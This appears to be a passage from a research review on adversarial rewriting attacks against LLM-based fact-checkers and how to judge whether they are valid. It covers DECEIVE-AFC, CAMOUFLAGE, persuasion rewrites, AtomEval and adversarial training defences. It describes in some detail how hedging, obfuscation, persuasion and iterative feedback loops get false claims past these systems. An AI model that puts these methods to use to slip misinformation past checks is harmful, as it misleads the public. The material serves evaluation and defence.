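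The transfer results are nevertheless the better evidence, because the loop gives the practice victim up to ten chances to fail. Suppose that a system gives a wrong answer 5% of the time at random, whatever the wording. Over ten independent tries, it would fail at least once with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Real errors are less independent than this, since a model that assigns high probability to an answer tends to repeat it. But a search that stops at the first wrong answer will pick up some chance errors. The search didn't use the other three systems to choose the rewrites, so their results don't have this bias.

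Ou and colleagues note that when the practice victim checked the original claims, it often found published fact-checks that contained the claim and its verdict. Any rewording that keeps the search engine from finding such an article could lower accuracy, even if it doesn't affect the model's reasoning.

The attack reduced accuracy more on claims counted as positive. The practice victim's precision and recall imply that its accuracy fell from 85% to 40% on those claims and from about 96% to 75% on the others. If "positive" means true, as it usually does in fact-checking, the rewrites were better at making the victim reject true claims than accept false ones. The paper doesn't define the term, so the reverse is possible.

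### How much of the fall comes from logical edits

The published results don't show whether the 25-point fall came mostly from merged claims and double negations or mostly from rare synonyms and missing names. Ou and colleagues give no success rates by strategy and don't count which strategies the successful rewrites used. The planning component can also switch strategies partway through.

DECEIVE-AFC beat spelling attacks on all three systems, but this doesn't show how much the logical changes contributed, because the attack also changed vocabulary and sentence structure and used feedback from a practice victim. The paper also compares the systems' explanations before and after the attack using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two sets of texts are. The score was 0.945 for failed attacks and 0.385 for successful ones. A successful attack of any kind would probably lower this score, because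 a model that changes its verdict has to justify a different conclusion.

A direct test would apply each strategy separately to the same claims and add a control rewrite of equal length that changes only the wording. It could also supply the correct evidence in half the runs to distinguish search errors from reasoning errors.

### A looser test for the final count

DECEIVE-AFC applies two standards for deciding whether a rewrite still makes the original claim.

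| Stage | Similarity score | Logical relation | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the loop | At least 0.85 | Each claim entails the other | No |
| Final count | At least 0.7 | No explicit contradiction | Only if the rewrite fails the stricter standard |

The NLI model DeBERTa classifies the logical relation. If it made no mistakes, the stricter standard would exclude most of the logical strategies, since only double negation reliably gives an equivalent claim. DeBERTa may reject even valid double negations, because similar NLI models have trouble with negation.

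The looser standard allows weaker, stronger and logically independent claims. Ou and colleagues relaxed it because misleading these systems often requires a subtle shift in meaning, but such a shift can also change the correct label. Suppose a film won one Oscar, for its music. The false claim "It won three Oscars" could become "It won at least one Oscar", which is true. The true claim "It won an Oscar" could become "It won an Oscar for its script", which is false. Neither rewrite contradicts the original, yet a system would be right to change its verdict in both cases.

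The similarity score may not catch such changes. *Manufactured Confidence (2026)*, a study of how language models store uncertain information, used a different similarity model and found that hedged versions of a claim scored about as close to the confident version as an ordinary paraphrase did. A threshold that lets paraphrases through would probably let hedged versions through too.

The human check is therefore the main protection, but the paper doesn't report how many rewrites needed it or how often the reviewers agreed. One experiment suggests that an unrestricted search for wrong verdicts produces many rewrites that change the claim's meaning, much like those Cen and colleagues reject. When Ou and colleagues switched off the meaning check inside the loop, 43.3% of rewrites changed the practice victim's verdict, but only 23.1% also passed the final standard. With the check on, the figures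 were 42.1% and 36.6%.

### Persuasive rewrites

For a sense of scale, *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests rewrites that aim to change only a claim's rhetoric. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote claims with 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans and appeals to popularity. The classifiers were trained on fact-checking data and given the correct evidence instead of searching the web, so the figures for FEVER claims measure only errors in the verdict step.

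| Attack | RoBERTa | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Persuasion, worst technique for each claim | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

A randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered RoBERTa's performance by 18 points, compared with 3 for a paraphrase. The larger drop is similar to those of HiSS and LEMMA, although the systems and datasets differ too much to rank them. In the last row, the attacker can see the classifier's scores and pick the most damaging of 15 versions of each claim.

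Part of the 18-point fall may come from rewrites that changed the claim's correct label. An annotator checked 30 rewrites per technique, and about 10% of those from the 15 techniques no longer had the original label, mostly because the evidence was no longer enough to show whether the claim was true or false. If the classifier got all such rewrites wrong, they would account for about 10 of the 18 points.

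With the evidence available, random persuasion mostly made the classifier reject true claims. RoBERTa rejected 39% of the true FEVER claims it had previously labelled correctly, but accepted only 7% of the false ones. The next table shows how often four of the techniques got a false claim accepted. The last column shows the drop in the share of correct evidence that a keyword search returned in its top five results.

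| Technique | FEVER: false claims accepted | FEVEROUS: false claims accepted | FEVER: evidence lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 38% | 15% | 52.8 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 |
| Red herring | 1% | 1% | 14.2 |

(FEVEROUS is a later dataset with longer claims and more evidence for each.)

Obfuscation, the most damaging technique, is largely a scope edit that replaces exact words with vaguer ones. In one example, the false claim that the ending of *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving became a claim about its "disconnect from the holiday season". "Unrelated to" creates a downward context, so the broader phrase makes the claim stronger, and it remains false. The rewrite also calls the disconnect "nuanced", which makes the comparison slightly less clear. The classifier accepted the new claim, even though the evidence described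 a Thanksgiving dinner at the end of the film.

Obfuscation damages both the search and the verdict, while repetition mostly affects the verdict. Like the Tautology attack, repetition adds no content but makes more of the words match the evidence. The red herring technique, which adds an unrelated topic, barely worked when the classifier had the evidence. The irrelevant statements in DECEIVE-AFC may therefore do little to disrupt the reasoning, though they could still mislead a search.

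### Stylistic rewrites that hedge

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on fact-checkers that retrieve evidence, including Perplexity's commercial system, Sonar. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. The attacker has ten tries and sees only whether the system answers true or false. The test used 500 political statements from LIAR-New. The table gives the success rates on claims that each system had labelled correctly before the attack.

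| System | Success rate | Success rate after simplifying the text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B with Google search) | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini with Google search) | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The average is 46.9%, but it falls to 30.2% without ClaimBuster, an early fact-checking service. ClaimBuster often answered "not enough information", which the test counted as an error. Like DECEIVE-AFC's practice victim, these systems had ten chances to make a random mistake.

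Although the attack is supposed to preserve meaning, its successful rewrites contained more words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly". Six of the nine published examples add a hedge or attribute the claim to somebody. One original claim was that "they" had passed the flu off as COVID-19 and would do the same with monkeypox and shingles. In the rewrite, the claim became that such a narrative exists and that some voices are concerned. The narrative does exist, so a system that answered "true" was arguably correct, but the test counted this as a successful attack.

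The study's human annotators judged whether two texts made the same core claim, and their instructions allowed differences in detail, so two texts they judged to match could still have different correct labels.

The last column of the table shows a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies the text before the system checks it. Bethany and colleagues chose this because the rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals. Simplification cut the attack's success rates by 40% to 65%. It also removes ambiguous qualifiers, so it can turn a hedged claim back into a plain one. This helps against an attacker who hedges a falsehood, but it could make a system reject a cautious statement that is true. The test covered only rewrites that had already succeeded, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

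Ou and colleagues suggest two other remedies that they did not test: training the model on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and checking its queries and evidence before the verdict.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published test of rewritten claims on a fact-checker that uses a model released in 2026. The closest tests use ordinary claims or altered evidence.

DECEIVE-AFC reduced the accuracy of DEFAME more than that of HiSS or LEMMA. Chen and colleagues ran DEFAME on 491 unaltered claims from AVeriTeC, and it labelled 70.8% correctly with GPT-4o, 73.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 66.9% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two newer models were not clearly better than GPT-4o on these claims. Both are open-weight models of moderate cost, so stronger 2026 models could do better.

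Larger models don't always judge evidence more accurately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

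Newer search systems may also give no answer when the evidence is poor. *DeepStress (2026)* tested search agents with less trustworthy sources. At its low setting, GPT-5-mini declined to answer in 22.5% of cases, up from 14.0%. At its high setting, it used up its search allowance in 62.7% of cases, up from 32.0%. If a rewritten claim has the same effect, the attack's measured success rate will depend on how the tester counts missing answers. A platform that blocks only claims judged false would let such a claim through, but one that sends unresolved claims to a human moderator could still catch it.

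## Telling a valid attack from a changed claim

The claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" is false, but changing the year to 2007 makes it true. A classifier that then switches its answer to Supported is right, but a tester who keeps the old label will record the switch as a successful attack.

A valid attack fools the classifier with a rewrite whose correct label is the one the attacker assumed. Cen and colleagues also require the rewrite to keep the original falsehood. "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2011" is still Refuted, so it meets the first requirement, but it fails the second because it gives a different false date. The first requirement is enough for testing whether a classifier can judge claims, but the second matters for testing whether somebody could get a particular falsehood past a filter.

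### Why similarity scores miss the change

Many testers use a similarity score to decide whether a rewrite still means the same thing. The BODEGA score, from the benchmark of the same name by Przybyła and colleagues, multiplies three numbers for each rewrite:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is

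1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

where one edit adds, removes or replaces a single character. The table applies this last formula to rewrites of the 2010 claim.

| Rewrite of the 2010 claim | Correct label | Character edits | Character score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... made in 2007 | Supported | 2 | 0.96 |
| ... is not an American film made in 2010 | Supported | 4 | 0.92 |
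| ... made in March 2010 | Refuted | 6 | 0.88 |
| ... made in 2010 and stars Adam Sandler | Refuted | 23 | 0.67 |
| It is not true that ... is not an American film made in 2010 | Refuted | 24 | 0.66 |

The two rewrites that make the claim true score highest, and the double negation, which is logically equivalent to the original, scores lowest.

BLEURT should correct some of this. Its training data includes contradictions, and Przybyła and colleagues chose it partly because a small edit, such as a negation, can reverse a text's meaning. But in their fact-checking task, the attacker may edit the evidence as well as the claim, so BODEGA scores the two separately and averages the scores. Unchanged evidence scores about 1. If BLEURT gives the 2007 rewrite only 0.4, the average is still 0.7, and the full BODEGA score is about 0.67.

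*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that compared the score with human judgement. Six teams attacked misinformation classifiers by changing words and characters. For the fact-checking task, annotators judged whether each of 100 successful rewrites per team kept the original meaning. The model under attack was a RoBERTa model that the organizers had trained to resist attacks. The last column multiplies the share of changed answers by the share of rewrites that kept the meaning.

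| Team | BODEGA score | Semantic score | Answer changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners, the two teams with the highest BODEGA scores, kept the original meaning least often. OpenFact's program often changed times and places, as in the 2007 rewrite. TextTrojaners chose replacement words that fitted the sentence, regardless of the original words. Both teams had higher semantic scores than MMU_NLP, even though MMU_NLP's rewrites nearly always kept the original meaning.

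None of these teams were trying to change the logic of a claim. A tester who changes it on purpose has even less reason to trust a similarity score.

### Four ways to find the correct label

Applying the logical rules in the label table for weaker, stronger, equivalent and negated claims takes almost no effort. The labels are correct if the tester has identified the relation correctly, but the table gives no definite label in several cases, and a careless template produces wrong labels, as "was never born" did. A program that identifies the relation automatically adds errors. The one discussed earlier mislabelled upward and downward contexts on about 12% of items.

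*Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes LAVA, an attack program that recomputes the label after every edit. It works on RuleTakers, a dataset of short texts of facts and rules, each with a query that either follows from the text or doesn't. Software generated these texts from logic programs, so every sentence has an exact formal version. LAVA edits the sentence and its formal version together, then passes the formal version to the solver ProbLog, which computes the new label.

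The attack makes three kinds of edit. It can negate the query, which swaps the label, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact, which keeps the label. It can also delete a sentence, in which case the solver must check whether the query still follows.

Gaskell and colleagues also used the solver to check two older attacks that replace words with synonyms. Both attacks targeted RoBERTa-large, which had scored 99.3% on the original test items.

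| Attack | Success with the old labels | Success with recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 81% | 22% |
| TextFooler | 84% | 10% |
| LAVA | Not applicable | 29% |

Their synonym example shows what causes the drop. One text contains the fact "Mark is smart" and the rules "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice", so it follows that John is nice. If an attack changes the fact to "Mark is intelligent", the first rule no longer applies. The victim may then classify "John is nice" as not following from the text, which matches the solver's answer.

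Most people would disagree with both of them, because an intelligent person is smart. The solver treats "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated symbols, so some of the drop from 84% to 10% reflects its literal reading of the text. The drop would probably be smaller if people had supplied the new labels.

Negating the query was the least useful of LAVA's three edits against this victim model. Without that edit, LAVA's success rate fell from 28.6% to 25.1%, compared with 10.0% without deletions and 10.9% without the replacement of facts by rules.

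The solver failed on fewer than 2% of rewrites, and LAVA counted those as unsuccessful attacks, so the method makes almost no errors within its own system. However, RuleTakers treats anything the text can't prove as false, so it has no counterpart to FEVER's Not Enough Information label. FEVER claims also don't come with formal versions. Somebody would have to translate each claim and its evidence into logic before using a solver, and any mistake in translation could produce a wrong label.

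An entailment filter uses an NLI model to check whether the original or the rewrite entails the other. It works on ordinary text and takes little enough compute to run on thousands of rewrites. However, the filter belongs to the same family of models as the victim, and NLI models make mistakes with negation and downward-entailing contexts. If the filter and the victim make the same mistake, the filter can reject exactly those rewrites that expose that mistake. Ou and colleagues used such a filter in DECEIVE-AFC, and AtomEval is built around one.

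**Human votes.** In the 2024 competition, each annotator took about an hour to judge 100 pairs. Two people judged each pair and a third settled disagreements, so 100 rewrites took two hours of work or a little more. At that rate, checking the 4,000 rewrites in the AtomEval study would take two people about 40 hours each.

The competition annotators' first answers agreed at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts who judged rewrites for Cen and colleagues reached 0.84, perhaps because they had a narrower question to answer. The competition's annotators had to judge whether the "core message" remained, and a hedged or slightly broader claim can keep its core message even when its correct label changes. For attacks on logic, it is better to show annotators the evidence and ask for the label, much as Zheng and Zhu did for NatLogAttack.

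| Method | What it costs | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Writing each rule once | About 12% of contexts mislabelled by one program |
| Symbolic solver | Text with an exact formal version | Solver fails on under 2% of rewrites |
| Entailment filter | One or more model runs per rewrite | 12.5% of 400 rewrites misjudged (AtomEval) |
| Human votes | About two hours per 100 rewrites | Agreement of 0.52 in one study and 0.84 in another |

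These errors come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A tester can also combine the methods, for example by using rules where the label is certain and human votes elsewhere.

### How AtomEval tests a rewrite

AtomEval applies an entailment filter to small parts of a claim. It works in five steps.

1. A trained model splits the original claim and the rewrite into "atoms". Each atom has a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as a negation, time, place, quantity, comparison or a word like "only".
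2. The program turns each atom of the original claim back into a sentence.
3. An NLI model checks whether the rewrite entails that sentence.
4. A separate check compares dates, months, quantities and words such as "only".
5. The rewrite passes if every atom of the original survives both checks.

One atom of the 2010 claim might have *Reign Over Me* as its subject, "made" as its relation and 2010 as a modifier. Nothing in the 2007 rewrite entails this atom, so the rewrite fails.

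Cen and colleagues then count only the rewrites that both fool the victim and pass the test. They call the result the validity-aware attack success rate:

VASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] × H(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ)

This is the formula for the ordinary success rate with one more factor, H, which is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if it fails.

The test requires the rewrite to entail the original, but not the reverse, so a rewrite can add any amount of information. Every rewrite that passes is therefore equivalent to the original or stronger. Stronger versions of a Refuted claim are always Refuted, so passing the test guarantees that the label still holds, as long as the NLI model is right. The study attacks only Refuted claims. For Supported claims, the same test would let through additions that the evidence doesn't support, so the tester would have to reverse its direction.

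An earlier version of the paper also treated some kinds of damage, such as drifting off the topic, as a matter of degree. The current version instead uses four diagnostic labels, which don't affect the success rate. Two describe rewrites that fail. "Evidence drift" means the rewrite replaces the false claim with something from the evidence, and "scope loss" means it drops or weakens a detail. The other two describe rewrites that pass but add something, one if the evidence supports the addition and the other if it doesn't.

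Cen and colleagues compared the test with human judgement on 400 rewrites. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| AtomEval: pass | 170 | 40 |
| AtomEval: fail | 10 | 180 |

About one in five of the rewrites that AtomEval accepts is therefore invalid. Splitting claims into atoms still helps a great deal. When the researchers instead judged each rewrite as a whole, the number of invalid rewrites accepted rose from 40 to 110.

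### Raw and validity-checked success

The main experiment used five kinds of rewriting. "Colloquial" rewrites change the vocabulary or tone. "Complex" rewrites follow Hidey's attacks and may introduce several claims, reasoning about dates, or ambiguous names. "Fact mixing" follows GEM, "omission" removes or weakens details, and "addition" inserts a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't mention. For each claim, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each wrote one rewrite of every kind. The table shows the success rate before and after the validity test.

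| Rewriting | Written by | Gemma-7B victim | BERT victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% → 2.4% | 12.7% → 10.3% |
| Colloquial | Mistral-7B | 40.5% → 4.8% | 25.7% → 9.7% |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% → 7.5% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.3% → 8.8% | 90.0% → 15.1% |
| Fact mixing | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% → 8.3% | 31.1% → 13.3% |
| Fact mixing | Mistral-7B | 37.1% → 4.3% | 58.6% → 14.2% |
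| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% → 2.1% | 25.1% → 1.5% |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.4% → 0.3% | 49.8% → 0.0% |
| Addition | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% → 2.9% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| Addition | Mistral-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 39.0% → 12.7% |

Omission by Mistral-7B changed Gemma-7B's verdict on 294 of 375 claims, which makes it look like the most damaging attack on that model, but only one of these rewrites passed the test.

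The test also changes which rewriting model does better. On complex rewrites against BERT, Mistral-7B has the higher raw success rate (90.0% against 57.1% for GPT-4.1), but after the test GPT-4.1 leads by 51.7% to 15.1%, because it kept the false claim in most of its successful rewrites and Mistral-7B usually did not.

The comparison between the victim models changes even more. If all ten rows count equally, attacks succeeded against Gemma-7B 35% of the time and against BERT 40% of the time, so they look about equally weak. After the validity test, the rates are 4.8% and 14.0%, which means that rewrites that kept the false claim fooled BERT about three times as often.

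The raw rate also counts correct changes of answer against a classifier, so better classifiers can look worse than they are, especially when the attacks come from a model like Mistral-7B, which often changes the claim's meaning.

A similarity filter would not have corrected these figures. Cen and colleagues also tried one that compares sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) and rejects rewrites with a similarity below 0.65. For GPT-4.1's omissions against Gemma-7B, this filter only lowered the success rate from 41.1% to 40.3%, while the validity test lowered it to 2.1%. The next table, which covers GPT-4.1's successful rewrites against BERT, shows why raising the threshold wouldn't help much.

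| Rewriting | Average similarity to the original | Share that passes AtomEval |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.90 | 100% |
| Colloquial | 0.88 | 81% |
| Omission | 0.84 | 6% |
| Complex | 0.80 | 90% |
| Fact mixing | 0.75 | 43% |

Omissions were on average more similar to the original than complex rewrites were, but almost none of the omissions kept the false claim. A similarity threshold that removed most omissions would probably remove most complex rewrites too.

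In a small follow-up, GPT-4.1 repaired 40 successful but invalid rewrites by restoring the lost content with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the test, but only nine still fooled the victim (seven of 20 aimed at BERT and two of 20 aimed at Gemma-7B). Most of the original rewrites therefore seem to have succeeded because they changed the content, not because their wording was unusual.

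### What AtomEval leaves out for scope and negation

AtomEval treats narrowing and broadening differently. If the original claim is "made in 2010", "made in March 2010" passes because it entails the original, while "made in the 2010s" fails because it doesn't, although the evidence refutes it just as clearly. The same problem affects a published example in which GPT-4.1 broadened "Danger UXB is a desk" to "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture". Cen and colleagues mark this as scope loss, but the broader claim is still false, since Danger UXB is a television series, and a classifier that accepted it would be wrong.

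Broadening may therefore sometimes fool a classifier, even though the rates for omission are near zero. Of Mistral-7B's 293 invalid omissions against Gemma-7B, AtomEval marked 133 as evidence drift, which means they had picked up content from the evidence. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 160 were still false. If some were, the share of claims on which an omission led to a real mistake lies between 0.3% and 78.4%.

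The uncertainty is greater because Cen and colleagues trained and tested their victim classifiers only on Supported and Refuted claims. One of Mistral-7B's omissions turned the desk claim into a vague remark about explosive devices and television settings. The evidence neither supports nor refutes this remark, so the correct label is Not Enough Information, which the classifiers had not learned to give. The training data also contained about 2.5 Supported claims for every Refuted one, which may have biased the classifiers towards Supported when a rewrite was unclear.

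AtomEval now includes negation as one of the modifiers attached to an atom. However, the explicit check in the fourth step covers dates, months, quantities and words such as "only", but not negation, so the NLI model has to detect a missing or added "not" without help from that check. The model's name lists FEVER among its training datasets, so it may have learned the same shortcut as the victim models, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. None of the five kinds of rewriting is based on negation, so the reported accuracy doesn't show how the test would handle a double negation.

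The date check might reject valid rewrites in downward contexts. "Reign Over Me was not made in 2007" is false, and the rewrite "Reign Over Me was not made in the 2000s" is stronger and also false, so it should pass. But a check that looks for the original date wouldn't find 2007 in the rewrite.

AtomEval's errors are also unevenly spread across kinds of rewriting. In the sample that people checked, it accepted 40 of 220 invalid rewrites, or 18%. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted about 53 of Mistral-7B's omissions against Gemma-7B, but it accepted only one in total. Most of the wrong acceptances must therefore come from other kinds of rewriting, so the validity-checked rates for those kinds are less certain. Cen and colleagues do not break the errors down by kind.

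Merged claims raise a different problem, because the atomic facts can stay the same while the connection between them changes. Zheng, Lapata and Pan, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built deceptive stories by rearranging true statements. Checkers that verify one fact at a time and language models that judge a text as a whole both scored below 65% AUC-ROC at separating deceptive texts from faithful ones, where guessing gives 50%.

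AtomEval compares a rewrite with an earlier claim rather than with a source, but it could miss the same kind of change. If the extractor records only the two facts in "Peter Yates directed Bullitt because Phillip D'Antoni produced it", a rewrite that replaces "because" with "and" will pass even though it drops the causal claim.

### FactEval and its 17 manipulations

*FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tests fact-checkers with a fixed list of edits, whereas Cen and colleagues start from whatever a language model writes. According to Liu and colleagues, FactEval applies 17 structured manipulations to claims and covers BERT and three larger language models: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 7B. All of them were vulnerable to minor edits. Llama 3 had the highest attack success rates, Gemma held up best when given few or no examples, and Mistral did better when asked to reason step by step.

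Liu and colleagues name typos, phonetic misspellings and tautology as especially disruptive. Of these, only tautology changes the logical structure of a claim. It is also an unusually clean test, because tautology can't change the correct label, so nobody has to check the rewrites for validity.

The survey's other word-level edits need more care. Replacing a word with a more general one is a scope edit, so the correct label depends on the context. Changing a date makes a different claim, as in the 2007 rewrite. Writing a number as a word doesn't change the logic. Benchmarks that average over all these edits mix ones that a good classifier should ignore with ones it should react to.

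### What a sound benchmark would report

Liu and colleagues note that research on attacked claims lacks a common evaluation framework, with standard models, measures and limits on how much an attacker may edit. They also expect an effective attack to keep the claim's label. That requirement suits typos, but it would exclude single negation and much of narrowing, which test whether the classifier's answer changes when the correct label does. A benchmark for scope, negation and merging has to include both edits that keep the label and edits that change it, and report the results separately, because a classifier that always repeats its earlier answer does well only on the first kind.

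The benchmark should start from claims with all three labels and use classifiers that can give all three. The label table then gives the correct label for equivalent rewrites, negations of the whole claim, weakened Supported claims and strengthened Refuted ones. People would still have to label the remaining cases, such as broadened false claims and narrowed true ones, using the evidence, because a wrong assumption about the label does the most damage in these cases.

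Each result would need at least two success rates besides the raw one. The first would count rewrites that the classifier labels incorrectly, given what the rewrite itself says. The second would count only those that also keep the original falsehood. The rewrite "Made in the 2010s" would count only towards the first. With both rates, readers could see how much of an attack's success consists of classifier errors and how much would help somebody spread the original claim.

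Testers should check validity on the successful rewrites themselves. Multiplying the raw success rate by the share of valid rewrites, as the potency score in the second FEVER competition does, can overstate valid success when invalid rewrites fool the classifier more often than valid ones. Suppose that half of 100 rewrites are valid, and that the classifier gives an answer scored as wrong on all 50 invalid rewrites but only 10 valid ones. The raw rate is 60%, and multiplying it by the valid share gives 30%, but the true rate of valid success is 10%.

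If a program checks the rewrites, people should measure its errors separately for each kind of edit, because its accuracy can be 87.5% overall but much lower on negation. The sample also has to be large enough, because with 100 checked rewrites, a share of 62%, such as TurQUaz's, has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

To identify the cause of an error, the benchmark also needs the two controls suggested earlier for DECEIVE-AFC: a reworded claim of equal length, and runs with the correct evidence supplied. If the attacker gets ten tries per claim, the unaltered claim should be run ten times too.

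## Defences: training on rewritten claims and checking claims part by part

Developers can use successful attacks as training data, because a valid attack pairs a misleading sentence with the label the classifier should have given it. They can also change how they use the classifier without retraining it, for example by checking a merged claim one part at a time.

### Training on edited meaning graphs

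Dhole and colleagues use AdvERSEM to produce training data as well as tests. GPT-4o does the rewriting in four steps.

1. It converts a claim into a graph in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that shows who did what, when and where, and ignores differences in grammar.
2. It edits the graph, for instance by attaching a source, a hedge or a negative mark.
3. It turns the edited graph back into a sentence.
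4. It compares the new sentence with the original, and the program discards the rewrite if the two don't have the planned relation.

The classifier then trains on the original claims and the remaining rewrites. For the false claim that *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, the graph links the concept "make" to the film and the year. Adding a negative mark to "make" produces "Reign Over Me was not made in 2010", and the planned label changes from Refuted to Supported. Attaching the mark to one concept determines what the negation covers before the program writes the sentence. But GPT-4o can make a mistake at any step.

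Dhole and colleagues designed 17 graph edits and trained only on those whose effect on the label they considered certain. They left out seven, including changing a quantity, weakening "must" to "might", and replacing "because" with "and". The training data therefore covers added details, hedges and negation, but not quantifiers or changes to how claims are joined.

### Results by type of edit

The researchers made 200 test claims by applying the edits to 20 claims from the second FEVER competition and correcting the rewrites by hand. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o-mini labelled correctly without training, after training on unedited claims, and after training on both unedited and edited claims.

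| Edit | Planned label | Claims | No training | Unedited claims | Edited claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic added | Kept | 20 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Source added | Kept | 20 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Smaller event added | Kept | 20 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Sentence structure reversed | Kept | 20 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Hedge | Kept | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Focus shifted | Kept | 20 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Adverb of degree changed | Reversed | 20 | 68 | 68 | 79 |
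| "Not" added | Reversed | 17 | 65 | 82 | 94 |
| "Not" removed | Reversed | 3 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| "Barely" or "hardly" inserted | Reversed | 20 | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| Hedge | Reversed | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Compared with training on unedited claims, training on edited claims raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy by 7.1 points, from 79.3% to 86.4%. Going by the percentages, that is 14 more correct answers, 13 of them on edits that reverse the label. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.0 points, from 74.9% to 77.9%, which is only six more correct answers, five of them on edits that keep the label. The two models improved mostly on different kinds of edits, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

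The 200 claims are also less informative than 200 unrelated claims would be, because they are rewrites of 20 originals. If a model misinterprets the evidence for one original, it may misclassify ten rewrites.

It is unclear how training on edited claims affects accuracy on unaltered ones. In one set of results, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.7%, which is one more correct answer in a test set of 78. In another table in the same paper, it fell from 89.7% to 86.3%, with no loss if the training set contained more of the edits that were hardest for the model. The edited claims helped more clearly when labelled data was scarce. With a third of the original training claims, accuracy was 82.9% with the edits and 80.0% without them.

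Most of the extra work comes before training. Calculating from the published percentages gives 627 training claims. With eleven edits for each, the rewriting and checking would take up to about 21,000 calls to GPT-4o. Running the trained classifier takes no more computation than it would without this defence.

### What wrong labels do to training

Unlike the test claims, the training claims had labels that were not checked by hand. When Dhole and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, the two matched in 23 of 24 cases (96%) where the edit was supposed to keep the label, but in only 13 of 33 (about 40%) where it was supposed to reverse it.

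A simple calculation shows why the lower figure matters. Suppose a classifier sees many similar rewrites, and a share r of them have the right label. If it gives the right label probability p, its average training loss is

L(p) = −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = r. With r = 0.96, the classifier learns the right answer and is almost certain of it. With r = 0.4, it learns to prefer the wrong answer. More data of the same kind would only make it settle on that answer more exactly. (With 33 claims, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the true share could be slightly above half.)

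GPT-4o-mini nevertheless improved on the hand-checked claims whose labels reverse. Perhaps it learned to change its answer whenever it saw a word such as "hardly" or "doubts". That would give correct answers on a test set where such edits reverse the label, but wrong answers on similar-looking edits that leave the label unchanged.

A test on new data fits this explanation. Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on FEVER claims and tested it on rewrites of real-world claims from AVeriTeC, using automatic labels. The table shows their results, averaged over the edits in each group.

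| Training | Label kept | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 39.5% |
| Unedited claims | 83.0% | 38.5% |
| Edited claims too | 78.8% | 59.7% |

The edited claims made the model change its answer more often, which lowered its score by about 4 points where it should have kept its answer. The gain of 21 points is hard to interpret, because it measures agreement with the kind of label that people often rejected. The automatic labels for FEVER rewrites with a "not" removed are especially suspect, because all seven models tested scored zero on them.

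The filter also removed most of the plain negations. Adding "not" to a whole claim should always contradict it, but only 45 of 429 such rewrites passed, along with 21 of 190 that removed a "not". GPT-4o often failed either to make the edit or to recognise the contradiction. Plain negations therefore make up less than 2% of the roughly 3,500 graph rewrites that passed.

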